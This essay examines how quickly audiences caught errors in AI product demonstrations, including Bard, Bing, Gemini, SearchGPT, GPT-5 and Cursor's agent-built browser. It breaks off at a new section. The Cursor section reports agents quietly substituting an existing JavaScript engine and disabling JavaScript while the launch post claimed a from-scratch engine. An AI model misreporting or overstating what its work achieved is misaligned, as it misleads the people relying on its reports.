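# Why large audiences miss errors in viral AI demonstrations, and what their silence shows

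## What counts as an error that an audience missed?

In February 2023 Microsoft showed reporters a new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and had it summarise a quarterly earnings report from the clothing company Gap. The chatbot put Gap's adjusted operating margin at 5.9% instead of 3.9%, and it forecast growing sales when Gap expected a decline (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the answers and published the errors the following week.

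Companies usually introduce their AI systems with a demonstration, a public showing of what the system can do, whether live, recorded or posted online. Its purpose is to persuade. Some demonstrations reach millions of people, and some contain errors, such as a false statement, a product that does not work, or a claim of success where there was none. Viewers sometimes point out an error publicly on the same day. Other errors go unchallenged for days, and presumably a few are never pointed out. Most outsiders have little besides the demonstration to judge the system by, so they may take the silence of millions of viewers as evidence that it contained no errors.

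Whether that conclusion is safe depends on what it means for an audience to miss an error. South West Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo* quotes Brereton as writing that "no one noticed" the Bing errors. Brereton could not have known that, since an accountant may have noticed the error in the margin figure and said nothing. Brereton could observe only that no objection had become widely known, which is a weaker fact with several quite different possible explanations.

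### Four steps between an error and a correction

An audience corrects an error only if someone checks the claim, recognises that it is wrong, says so in public, and is heard by the people who saw the original. Different people can take different steps.

In an invented example, two million people watch a video that a company posted of its AI assistant planning a Sunday outing. The assistant says the last train home leaves at 23:40, but the train actually leaves at 22:40.

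Perhaps none of the viewers opens the timetable. Perhaps a few hundred do, but they land on the Saturday page, find a 23:40 train there and decide that the assistant was right. A conductor who works on that line might notice the mistake but assume that somebody has already mentioned it. Or the conductor might post a correction that eleven people read while the video goes on collecting views. In all these cases, anyone who looks under the video a week later will see praise, jokes and no correction, just as they would if the last train really did leave at 23:40.

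The chance that a correction gets through is a product:

P(corrected) = P(checked) × P(recognised, if checked) × P(said, if recognised) × P(heard, if said)

If four independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 41%. The error would then survive more often than not, although no single step looks weak. A larger audience makes it more likely that somebody checks, but a correction also has to reach more people.

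The conductor's silence may be the least intuitive of these failures, since speaking up takes so little effort, but survey answers suggest that it is common. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation* reports that many people think it important to counter false posts but do not always do so, or may assume that others will. Respondents also said they were more likely to step in when a friend or relative had posted the falsehood than when a stranger had. The survey covered misinformation in general, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do. Still, the finding about strangers may apply to a technology company's launch video, since most viewers have no personal connection to the company.

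An audience has missed an error as of a given date if no correct objection has yet reached that audience. A handful of people can therefore know about an error that an audience of two million has missed.

### Three kinds of fault

The Gap figures were a wrong answer from the AI chatbot, and the demonstration passed them on. Microsoft's staff also played a part by presenting the example without catching the mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, found it baffling that such mistakes had got into a big launch and asked whether nobody had thought to check the examples.

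Human mistakes in presenting results are a separate kind of error. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025, it showed bar charts of the model's scores on standard tests. In one chart, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In a second chart, about deception by the model, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out these errors on the day of the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that staff had been working late and that "human error got in the way", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. He added that the blog post and the technical document published with the model were accurate. If so, the chart errors came from a tired team and are almost no evidence about GPT-5.

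Outsiders can't tell from the screen whether ChatGPT made the charts, so they have to rely on OpenAI's word. FlowingData remarked that OpenAI had not said whether it did. If ChatGPT did make them, the crooked bars were at least partly a failure of the AI.

The remaining fault is a staged or edited demonstration, in which the AI's answers may be good but the events did not happen as the audience sees them. Viewers need different information to catch each of the three faults. They can see on the screen that a bar is too short for its label, but they needed a second, public document to check the Gap figures. Staging may leave no trace on the screen, and if so, viewers have to learn how the company made the video. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a given person or audience finds an error that is there, probably differs a good deal among the three.

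### Google's Gemini video

The best-known staged demonstration is "Hands-on with Gemini", which Google released on 6 December 2023 to introduce its Gemini models. A person draws, gestures, performs a cup trick and talks, and Gemini seems to watch, listen and answer in real time. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch. The TechCrunch writer admitted being impressed at first.

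The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was the first to report what was wrong, in *Google's Gemini looks remarkable, but it's still behind OpenAI*. Olson asked Google, and a spokesperson replied that staff had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gemini had not been responding to speech or video.

Google had published an account of the real procedure on launch day. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), by a creative director at the company, gives pictures and prompts that readers can compare with the video. In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Gemini announces that the game is rock, paper, scissors. In Chen's account, Gemini interpreted the picture of a fist alone as a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game after receiving all the gestures together with the typed question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a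 game." For the cup trick, the prompt numbered the cups, stated where the ball was and gave two worked examples of a swap before Gemini had to work out a third. Chen adds that Gemini does not always get this right and sometimes fails when two empty cups are swapped.

The video also appears to show Gemini inventing a geography game on request. But the prompt in Chen's account already contained the game's rules, as BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* pointed out.

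Google did attach some warnings. A caption at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout". In the description, below the "more" button, Google disclosed that it had cut the waiting times and trimmed the answers, and a link beside that text led to Chen's account. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* gives the wording and placement of these notices. Neither the caption nor the quoted description mentions still images or typed prompts, so viewers had to follow the link to learn about them.

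Google defended the substance of the video as genuine. "All the prompts and the model responses are real," said Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that she called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, said the video illustrated what products built on the model "could look like" and that Google made it to inspire developers. He also posted a recording of Gemini responding to images and text much as it had in the video (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023).

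This has some merit. TechCrunch called the video fake despite a spokesperson's protest, but accepted that Gemini did seem to have generated the responses. Chen presents the prompts as "some of" the approaches used for the video, so they may not match it word for word. In Vinyals's recording, Gemini put the planets in order without the hint about distance from the sun that appears in Chen's version, though with other coaching.

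But this defence does not address the main criticism. Critics generally objected that the video presented a fluent spoken conversation about live events when no such conversation had occurred, rather than that Google had written Gemini's lines. Shortening the prompts could also mislead viewers, since cutting "Hint: it's a game" saves only a second or two but makes an answer that relied on a hint look like unaided insight. A demonstration that shows something that never happened makes a false claim of success, even if every sentence in it is authentic, and it is reasonable to count that as an error.

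The audience partly missed the problem, and the four steps help to show where. From the start, viewers could find the facts in a couple of clicks, so a lack of checking explains more than any difficulty in recognising the problem. Some Google employees recognised it and complained, but inside the company, where viewers could not hear them. The Decoder relayed press reports of their criticism two days after the launch, and by then Olson's column had made the objection public. Yet the video remained available on its own for another nine months, and someone who found it in the spring of 2024 could easily have watched it without seeing any of the criticism.

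The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body brought this to an end. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) records that Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the standalone video from search results but keep it viewable alongside Chen's explanation. The body did not rule on whether the video had misled anyone.

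### Why known cases cannot give a rate

Every error described so far is one that somebody found, because nobody can give an example of an error that is still undiscovered. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists the Bing demonstration as *Incident 504*, and the entry exists because Brereton checked. Without that check, there might be no entry, and people might now believe the demonstration had no errors.

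This is a selection problem, which is worse than a shortage of data. Suppose a diligent researcher collects thirty errors from AI demonstrations. If audiences catch nearly every error, there were about thirty in total; if they catch one in a hundred, there were about three thousand. The list is the same in both cases, and making it longer does not help, because any new case would also be an error that somebody found.

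The list misleads in other ways too. An average of the delays before discovery leaves out errors not yet discovered, so it makes audiences look quicker than they are. Errors that are easy to check will be overrepresented. Some objections are also false alarms, which claim an error where there is none. Willison repeated Brereton's complaint that Bing had described a cordless pet vacuum as having a cord, but later apologised to Bing after learning that a corded version existed, with a cord of exactly the length stated. The database entry still mentions "non-existent pet vacuums features" among the alleged falsehoods, which seems to come from the same complaint.

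Estimating how often people miss errors requires a count of errors that does not depend on the people being tested. Researchers can get one by planting errors, recording them and counting how many are found. Software engineers adopted this method in the 1970s to estimate how many bugs their testing had missed. If testers find 5 of 20 planted bugs, they detect about a quarter of bugs. If they also find 6 genuine bugs, there were probably about 24, so about 18 remain. This estimate works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Researchers have run such experiments with AI errors, but their volunteers read closely for a researcher, unlike someone watching a launch video over lunch.

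A later audit avoids that difficulty because it examines the material a real audience had, but more closely. For example, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron, its other clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, suddenly faced new auditors, suspicious journalists and investors hoping to profit from bad news. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

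They assume that the share of companies committing fraud before the collapse, f, was the same for Andersen's clients as for other companies. Let d be the chance that fraud comes to light under normal scrutiny and D the chance under heavy scrutiny. Fraud surfaces at a rate of f × d among ordinary companies and f × D among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the unknown f and leaves d/D. Since D cannot exceed 1, this ratio is an upper bound on d.

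Dyck and colleagues got ratios between 0.29 and 0.52, depending on the measure of misconduct. Their best estimate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three, and possibly more, go undetected in normal times. The frauds were alleged, since the companies settled out of court, and the method fails if Andersen's clients were already more prone to fraud than other companies. They cite earlier studies that found no such difference.

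The same method can be applied to AI demonstrations, but the one-third figure cannot, because the errors are mostly of another sort and few people have a legal duty to look for them. An auditor would sample demonstrations whether or not anyone had complained, have specialists check every claim, and count how many of the errors someone had already publicly objected to. The inquiry into the Gemini video was not an audit of this kind, even though the advertising body described it as routine monitoring. It covered one video that the press had criticised months before, and it ended without a finding.

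## How long did errors in AI launch demonstrations go unnoticed?

In most of the well-known cases, somebody objected publicly within about two days. The errors in Microsoft's Bing demonstration went publicly unchallenged for six days, although anyone could have checked the numbers in the chatbot's summary against the original document.

Each delay here runs from when a company published its demonstration to the first known objection by anyone. An earlier objection may have gone unread, so the true delays could be shorter. The measured delays cover only errors that somebody eventually caught.

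### Bard and the first picture of an exoplanet

On Monday 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with a blog post and a short animation on Twitter. In the animation a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old. One of Bard's three answers is that Webb "took the very first pictures" of a planet beyond our solar system. But a team using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004, and Webb launched in 2021.

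Bard's claim that Webb took the first picture of an exoplanet was close to a true one. Webb took its first picture of an exoplanet, HIP 65426 b, in 2022, and Payload, a space-industry newsletter, blamed Bard's mistake on the phrasing. A reader with no interest in astronomy could easily miss the difference between "its first" and "the first".

Astronomers noticed the error in Bard's claim that the Webb telescope took the first picture of an exoplanet. Grant Tremblay, an astrophysicist at the Center for Astrophysics, posted a correction on 7 February 2023 that named the earlier observation, from 2004. In a second post, he added that Google's ordinary search engine gave the right answer. BGR's *Bard, Google's New AI Chatbot, Gave The Wrong Answer* (2023) reproduces both posts with their dates. Isabel Angelo wrote on the same day that a simple Google search disproved the claim, in a post that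 Digital Trends reproduces. Bruce Macintosh, who directs the University of California's observatories, suggested that Google find a better example, noting that he had imaged an exoplanet 14 years before Webb's launch.

Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) credits Reuters with first pointing out the error, but that report came out on 8 February, a day after Tremblay's post. The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) fits both dates because it credits Reuters and *New Scientist* with first spotting the mistake and the experts' objections to it. The first objection therefore came after about a day, and the first news reports after about two. By then the advertisement had more than a million views.

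Google replied that the mistake highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that it was starting one that week with outside testers. TechSpot's *Google AI chatbot Bard dishes up wrong answer in first demo* (2023) found that the post was still online, and the same answer still in the blog announcement, after the error had become news.

The case became famous because the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell. Reuters reported that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday. Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts* put the loss at about $100 million, which cannot be right. Gordon gives the fall in the share price as 8%, so a $100 million loss would mean the whole company was worth $1.25 billion, when it was worth roughly a thousand times as much.

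Even the correct figure is a poor measure of what the error cost. Reuters attributed the fall to both the wrong answer and a Google event in Paris the same day that failed to impress investors. According to Gizmodo, the presenters at that event had to skip a live demonstration because the phone they needed was missing. The analyst Dan Ives called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven" in Reuters' *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (2023). Investors already feared that Google was falling behind, and nobody has separated the effect of that fear from the effect of the wrong answer about a telescope.

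### Bing's figures for Gap

Microsoft presented the new Bing to reporters at its headquarters on Tuesday 7 February, the day after Google posted the Bard animation. Microsoft did not stream the event live but put a video online the same day, according to OnMSFT's *The webcast for today’s “new Bing” announcement is up, watch it now* (2023).

The presenter, Yusuf Mehdi, told the audience that the searches were real but that Microsoft had recorded them the day before so that nobody would have to watch him type. Kniskern's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* mentions this in passing, but it matters for judging Microsoft because the company had Bing's answers for about a day before presenting them.

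For the financial example, Mehdi opened Gap's investor website and asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results. "Very cool. A massive time savings," he said of the answer. He then had Bing compare Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, in a table. Gap had announced these results publicly on 17 November (Gap Inc., 2022). The "adjusted" figures in the announcement leave out one-off items such as the sale of a building. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

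| Item | Bing's answer | Gap's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 before adjustment |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
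| Sales outlook | Growth in the low double digits for the full year | Possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |
| Cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |

Bing got the sales figure right but mislabelled the gross margin, a mistake a hurried person might make. The operating margin and earnings per share are worse errors, because neither 5.9% nor $0.42 appears anywhere in Gap's announcement. Bing described the $0.42 as adjusted for tax effects as well, but that doesn't explain the figure. Gap's adjusted earnings of $0.71 per share include a tax benefit of about $0.33, and subtracting it leaves $0.38. Bing also said that Gap had "reaffirmed" its forecast for the year, but South West Times reported that Gap had withdrawn that forecast in August.

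Bing also got Lululemon's figures wrong, giving its gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9% and its earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00.

Dmitri Brereton reported these errors on Monday 13 February, six days after the event, in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). He told CNBC that he had not been looking for errors at first, and noticed them only when he examined the answers more closely for a comparison of the Microsoft and Google launches. The errors might have gone unnoticed for longer if he had chosen another subject.

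Without Brereton, the errors would perhaps not have gone unnoticed for much longer. Kniskern notes that another researcher had also published errors from the demonstration and accused Brereton of plagiarism. Brereton denied it and considered it more likely that several people had thought to check. If so, at least two people, out of everyone who had seen the video or read about it, independently found errors within about a week.

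Other people then found more errors. After a post about Bard's mistake on the blog Pixel Envy, reader Nick Jarman replied with one from a sample prompt on Bing's homepage. Pixel Envy's *Bing Also Flubs Its Demos* describes the prompt, a pop quiz that asked which artist had released three albums, though each was by a different artist. Bing answered Dua Lipa, who had made one of them.

Microsoft said that it was aware of the findings, expected mistakes during a preview, and needed feedback to improve the system. It had warned users from the start, in Bing's disclaimer, that "surprises and mistakes are possible" and that they should check the facts.

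### One week, two very different delays

Brereton complained that everyone had noticed Google's single error but missed Bing's larger ones. The comparison is useful because the rival companies gave their demonstrations a day apart, to much the same technology press.

Knowledge is part of the explanation. Tremblay could see that Bard was wrong without looking anything up. Nobody could have done the same with Bing's error about Gap's operating margin, except perhaps someone in Gap's finance department. The Bing error was easier to check, but a margin of 5.9% is ordinary for a clothing retailer, so even an experienced accountant would have had no reason to suspect it.

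The format probably affected the delay too. Bard's false sentence was one of three in a short animation that people could read in full on their phones. Bing's figures appeared in a long presentation, after a vacuum cleaner comparison and a holiday itinerary. Mehdi praised the summary for saving the time it would take to read the original document, and a viewer who accepted that had no reason to open the document. Brereton later told Motherboard that people rely on search engines for quick, accurate answers and will not check what they get.

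The Bard story may also have drawn attention away from Microsoft's errors. On Wednesday 8 February the news was that Google had stumbled and Microsoft had not, so reporters covering that contrast had little reason to go back over Microsoft's event. This is a guess that can't be proved from one week of news.

The people making corrections also made mistakes. Brereton criticised Bing's figure for merchandise margin, which was correct, and gave the adjusted fall as 480 basis points, which is the unadjusted figure. Gordon's article on the two demonstrations misreports Bard as claiming that Webb was the first telescope to *discover* an exoplanet. It also dates the first discovery to 2004, although astronomers had been discovering exoplanets since the 1990s. Gizmodo had to correct its definition of "exoplanet". The main errors by Bard and Bing were real, but objections to such demonstrations need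 checking too.

### SearchGPT sends a visitor to a closed box office

OpenAI announced SearchGPT, a prototype search engine, on 25 July 2024. In the video that came with the announcement, a user searches for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The first result is An Appalachian Summer Festival, listed as running from 29 July to 16 August.

The festival ran from 29 June to 27 July, so a person who relied on the video would have arrived after the festival had ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's SearchGPT demo fail* explains that the wrong dates were the days on which the festival's box office would be closed. SearchGPT had presented them as the dates of the festival itself. Somebody who quickly checked the festival's website for "July 29" might well have found it there and could have made the same mistake.

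*The Atlantic* reported the error on the day of the launch, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database. The article says the announcement came "early this afternoon", so the delay was a matter of hours. Anyone with the festival's real dates could have caught the error. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, acknowledged it and said, "This is an initial prototype, and we'll keep improving it."

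*The Atlantic* also licensed its content to OpenAI, and the magazine's chief executive praised the arrangement in OpenAI's announcement, as Fortune (2024) reported. The magazine's journalists still criticised the product on the same day. Commercial ties may discourage objections, but they did not prevent this one.

The Decoder seems too generous to OpenAI in treating the episode as evidence that such errors are subtle and hard to detect. The error was easy to miss without looking up the festival, but it was not hard to find, since a journalist did so in an afternoon. OpenAI had also chosen the example itself and recorded the video in advance.

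Investors reacted differently to the error in OpenAI's video than they had to Bard's mistake. OpenAI's arrival frightened the market, and Google's shares began to fall within minutes of the announcement and ended the day down 3%.

### Gouda and the Super Bowl

Google's campaign for the February 2025 Super Bowl included a video for each American state, each showing a small business that used Gemini. In the Wisconsin video, the owner of a cheese shop asks Gemini for a description of smoked Gouda. The text on the screen includes the claim that Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption".

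Google posted the videos before the game, and viewers objected "almost immediately", according to Android Authority (2025). They did not need training to find the number odd. One of them was Nate Hake, a travel blogger. Marketing-Interactive quotes a critic who wrote that "Cheddar and mozzarella would like a word".

Proving the Gouda figure wrong was harder, because people eat a great deal of cheese that international statistics don't cover well. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist, could only guess in Fortune (2025) that the world's most popular cheese was Indian paneer or one of the fresh cheeses of South America and the Near East. PC Gamer's *Google's AI made up a fake cheese fact* traced the figure to the Gouda page of cheese.com, so a viewer who searched the web might have found apparent confirmation.

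Jerry Dischler, president of Google's cloud applications business, replied to Hake that the figure was "not a hallucination", meaning that Gemini had not invented it. He wrote that "multiple sites across the web include the 50-60% stat", and that users could always check the sources. This plausibly explains how the number got into the text, but it is a weak defence of the advertisement, because the statement was false wherever it came from. Critics also pointed out that Gemini gave no source for the figure.

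Google then replaced the number with a description of Gouda as one of the most popular cheeses. PC Gamer reported that Google made the change in every live copy of the advertisement, including the one broadcast during the game. Google told Marketing-Interactive that it had asked the shop's owner what he would have done, and that he had suggested having Gemini rewrite the description. The shop also removed the figure from its website.

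Replacing a video in place corrects the error for future viewers but also removes the evidence. Marketing-Interactive's reporters could not verify the critics' claim about missing sources because the original was already gone when they looked. Anyone who watches the advertisement today will not see the error that the complaints describe. The error remains documented only because people like Hake kept copies.

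Press reports later raised a more serious objection. They traced the shop's description of Gouda to an archived copy of its website from 2020, some years before Gemini existed. PhoneArena's *Google's completely made up Gemini AI scene cut from Super Bowl ad* calls the scene fabricated, but notes that Google continued to maintain that Gemini had written the text. If the reports are right, Dischler was correct that Gemini had not hallucinated the number, but only because Gemini had not written the sentence. The advertisement would then be, like Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video, a staged event with a false claim of success.

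Viewers could doubt the cheese statistic from general knowledge, but somebody had to think of looking up an old version of a small shop's website to doubt the authorship.

### GPT-5's charts and its explanation of flight

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream at 17:00 UTC on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, though far fewer people would have watched the launch. Viewers may have been unable to post objections alongside the video. The opening post of *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a forum thread for the event, says that comments on these streams are usually turned off and invites people to post in the thread instead.

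The inaccurate bar charts appeared five minutes into the video and again after half an hour. Viewers only had to compare the bars with their labels to see the errors, and FlowingData and others objected the same day. Disney (2026) called the errors "blindingly obvious" in *GPT-5 Thoughts*, a post written on the day of the livestream, though it carries a later date.

Viewers can see that a chart is wrong without knowing which part is wrong. In the chart about deception, GPT-5 had a higher number than OpenAI's older model o3 but a shorter bar. The viewers who objected were right that there was an error, but they could not have worked out from the chart alone whether it was in the number or the bar. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's written announcement, describes GPT-5 as less deceptive than o3 "across the board". If that is true, the number was wrong and the bar was closer to correct, though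 a viewer might naturally have trusted the number.

The same livestream contained a very different kind of error. A presenter asked GPT-5 to explain the Bernoulli effect and the shape of aircraft wings, then to build an interactive illustration. GPT-5 wrote that air passing over the curved top of a wing "has to travel farther in the same amount of time" and therefore moves faster, according to viewers who copied out the answer that day.

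Physicists call this the equal-transit-time misconception. The full argument goes as follows. Air divides at the front edge of the wing, and some goes over the top and some underneath. The two streams must meet again at the back edge at the same moment. The top surface is curved and so longer, which means that the upper air has to move faster. By Bernoulli's principle, faster air has lower pressure:

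p + ½ρv² = constant

Here p is the pressure, ρ is the density of the air and v is its speed, along a smooth flow without friction. The pressure is then higher under the wing than above it, and the difference pushes the wing up.

The explanation wrongly assumes that the two streams must meet again. When engineers release pulses of smoke in a wind tunnel, the smoke above the wing reaches the back edge well before the smoke below it, and the two halves never rejoin. The air above does move faster and have lower pressure, but this is because the wing bends the flow and turns air downwards. A thin sail produces lift even though its two sides are equally long, so the length of the surface cannot be the cause.

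Some commentators defended GPT-5's answer as a simplification of the kind that a physicist might offer to children. A rough calculation with round numbers is one way to test that defence. Take a light aircraft that weighs 1,100 kg, has 16 square metres of wing and flies at 60 metres per second, and suppose that the top of the wing is 2% longer than the bottom. If the streams had to meet, the upper air would move 2% faster. With air at 1.2 kg per cubic metre, the difference in pressure would be

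½ × 1.2 × 60² × (1.02² − 1) ≈ 87 pascals

Over the whole wing this gives about 1,400 newtons, enough to hold up about 140 kg. The aircraft weighs nearly eight times that, so it would stay on the ground. The explanation is not a good simplification, because it doesn't get the size of the effect even roughly right. GPT-5's conclusions about speed and pressure were correct, but the reason it gave for them was false, so the demonstration did contain an error. The error was awkward because OpenAI compared GPT-5 to a friend "with PhD‑level intelligence".

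People objected to the wing explanation as quickly as to the charts. Programmers on the forum Hacker News were arguing about it on the day of the launch. Some called the answer plainly wrong, others called it correct but incomplete, and a few offered corrections that contained bad physics. Disney had read that Wikipedia lists the explanation as a common misconception, but still found it hard to tell from watching whether the details of the demonstration were right. An ordinary viewer who came across the argument would probably have learned little more than that some people doubted the answer.

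### Did harder checks take longer?

Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video adds one more case to compare.

| Demonstration | Known audience | What a viewer needed | First known objection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 6 February 2023 | Over 1 million views | Some astronomy, or one web search | Tremblay and Angelo | About 1 day |
| Bing, 7 February 2023 | Reporters, then an online video | Gap's announcement and some minutes | Brereton, or the other researcher | Up to 6 days |
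| Gemini video, 6 December 2023 | About 1 million views in a day | Google's own account, or a question to Google | Olson | Under 2 days |
| SearchGPT, 25 July 2024 | Unknown | The festival's dates | *The Atlantic* | Hours |
| Gouda figure, early 2025 | Unknown | A passing acquaintance with cheese | Hake and others | Very short, exact time unknown |
| GPT-5 charts, 7 August 2025 | Unknown | A look at the bars | FlowingData and others | Same day |
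| GPT-5 wing, 7 August 2025 | Unknown | The physics of lift | Hacker News users | Same day |

The error in the wing explanation took more expertise to recognise than the errors in the Gap figures, but people noticed it sooner, so the need for expertise did not determine the delay. In a large, mixed audience, people may even notice an error sooner when recognising it takes expertise, because the few who have that expertise recognise it without effort and often care about the subject. Macintosh, for example, had taken pictures of exoplanets himself.

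The effort needed to check a claim explains the timing a little better. Viewers could spot the chart errors at a glance, and did so within hours. Finding the errors in the Gap figures took a patient comparison with a second document, and they went unnoticed for days. The SearchGPT error doesn't fit this pattern, since finding it also required an outside source and nothing about it looked suspicious, yet *The Atlantic* reported it the same afternoon.

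Seven cases with only one long delay can't firmly establish a pattern of this sort. Apart from Bing's, every error with a known discovery date was noticed within two days. The launch date may explain why Bing was different. In February 2023, journalists were not used to checking the sample answers in a chatbot launch. By July 2024, they had seen Bard and Bing fail, and *The Atlantic*'s article on SearchGPT complains that such errors keep happening. Reporters who expected an error had reason to look up the festival in the SearchGPT demonstration, but Brereton was not expecting one from Bing in 2023.

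The alternative explanation is that Bing's errors went unnoticed because they were dull. A wrong operating margin for a clothing company is unlikely to bother experts, and it makes a poor joke. If so, similar errors in later launches may still be unnoticed and therefore missing from the table.

A launch from 2026 could separate the two explanations if its error was as dull as the one about Gap's margin and reporters were by then in the habit of checking. The best-known dispute of that year is not a suitable test, because it concerned a web browser that the coding company Cursor said its AI agents had built, and outsiders could examine the code. Checking has also become easier since 2023. A viewer can now give an AI model Gap's announcement and Bing's summary and ask for the differences, which takes about a minute, but the viewer still has to suspect that the summary needs checking.

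## Does it help when the audience can inspect the code or the proof?

People who doubted Google's Gemini video had to rely on Google's account of how staff had made it. They had no artefact to inspect, such as the code, proof, data or logs behind a demonstration. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, did provide one in January 2026, when it published the code of a web browser that it said its AI agents had written. Any programmer could test the claim without asking the company anything.

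### Cursor's browser

On 14 January Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the company had built a browser with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. He said it had more than three million lines of code and an engine written "from-scratch", and added that it "kind of works". The post had over 6 million views by 23 January (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

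Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, was more cautious on Cursor's blog. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* is mainly about how to coordinate hundreds of agents, with the browser as the test case. Lin put the code at over a million lines and included screenshots, but never stated that the browser worked. One Hacker News commenter called the blog's wording conservative, and another replied that it still implied a working browser.

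Programmers have to compile this kind of code, which means translating it into a program that a computer can run. A developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile it, and the compiler stopped with 34 errors. The developer then tested the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*).

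Lin explained the failures in an interview published a week later, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 agents had worked at once and saved thousands of versions an hour. Requiring every version to compile would have made the agents wait for one another, so Lin let them introduce small errors and fix them a few versions later. Even if each error is fixed quickly, the code as a whole can almost never compile, because some agent is always halfway through a change.

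At a thousand versions an hour, the agents would produce 100 versions in six minutes. If they were still working at that pace, the test by embedding-shapes is weak evidence about the whole week. It is good evidence that Cursor published a browser nobody could run without repairing it first.

The first objection is hard to date. Post IDs on X encode the time of posting, and they show that one developer's report came about 3.3 hours after Truell's announcement. The developer needed two hours of fixing errors to get the browser to compile, and some pages then took a minute to load. The post by embedding-shapes followed on 16 January. People mostly objected just as fast to errors in the launch videos of earlier years, so publishing the code doesn't seem to have made them object much sooner. It did make the objection harder to dismiss, because anyone could run the same command and get the same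 errors.

A second dispute concerned the words "from-scratch". nindalf, a Hacker News commenter, opened the file that lists the browser's outside components. Two of them, which read web pages' HTML and CSS, came from Servo, an existing browser engine that Mozilla started. Another was QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that Cursor's browser was "just servo" with extra steps.

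That went too far. Lin replied that the project had its own JavaScript engine and its own code for many other parts. Another commenter, who had written the page-layout library Taffy, confirmed that the browser used it but thought the code for older kinds of layout was custom. Lin later told Willison that an agent had added QuickJS to avoid waiting for the agents building the custom engine. The instructions didn't specify how much the agents should write themselves. An agent had also switched JavaScript off, so the "custom JS VM" in Truell's post existed but didn't run.

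Cursor repaired the code, and the newest version compiled within hours of the user embedding-shape starting a Hacker News discussion. Unfamiliar usernames in the project's history led embedding-shape to suspect that people had made the repairs by hand. By 19 January Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working window, where Google's home page was legible despite a huge stray plus sign. Willison had predicted that a browser built mostly by AI would appear in 2029, and called the result "very impressive".

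Others were less enthusiastic. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes the developer Oliver Medhurst, who found it impressive that the browser worked at all but called it "definitely not a good browser engine". By then, Cursor was claiming little more than that. Its engineer Jonas Nelle told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser, but that earlier models could not have done as well. Lin said that the team had never meant it to be a usable product and wanted to observe how a large group of agents behaves.

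Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then wrote a rival browser with a single AI agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and used no outside libraries for Rust, the programming language of both projects. This is evidence against the need for a swarm of agents, but it supports Truell's broader point that AI could now write a browser. Truell's post was wrong mainly about how finished and how original Cursor's browser was.

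### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many unsolved problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. Epoch AI counts 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved.

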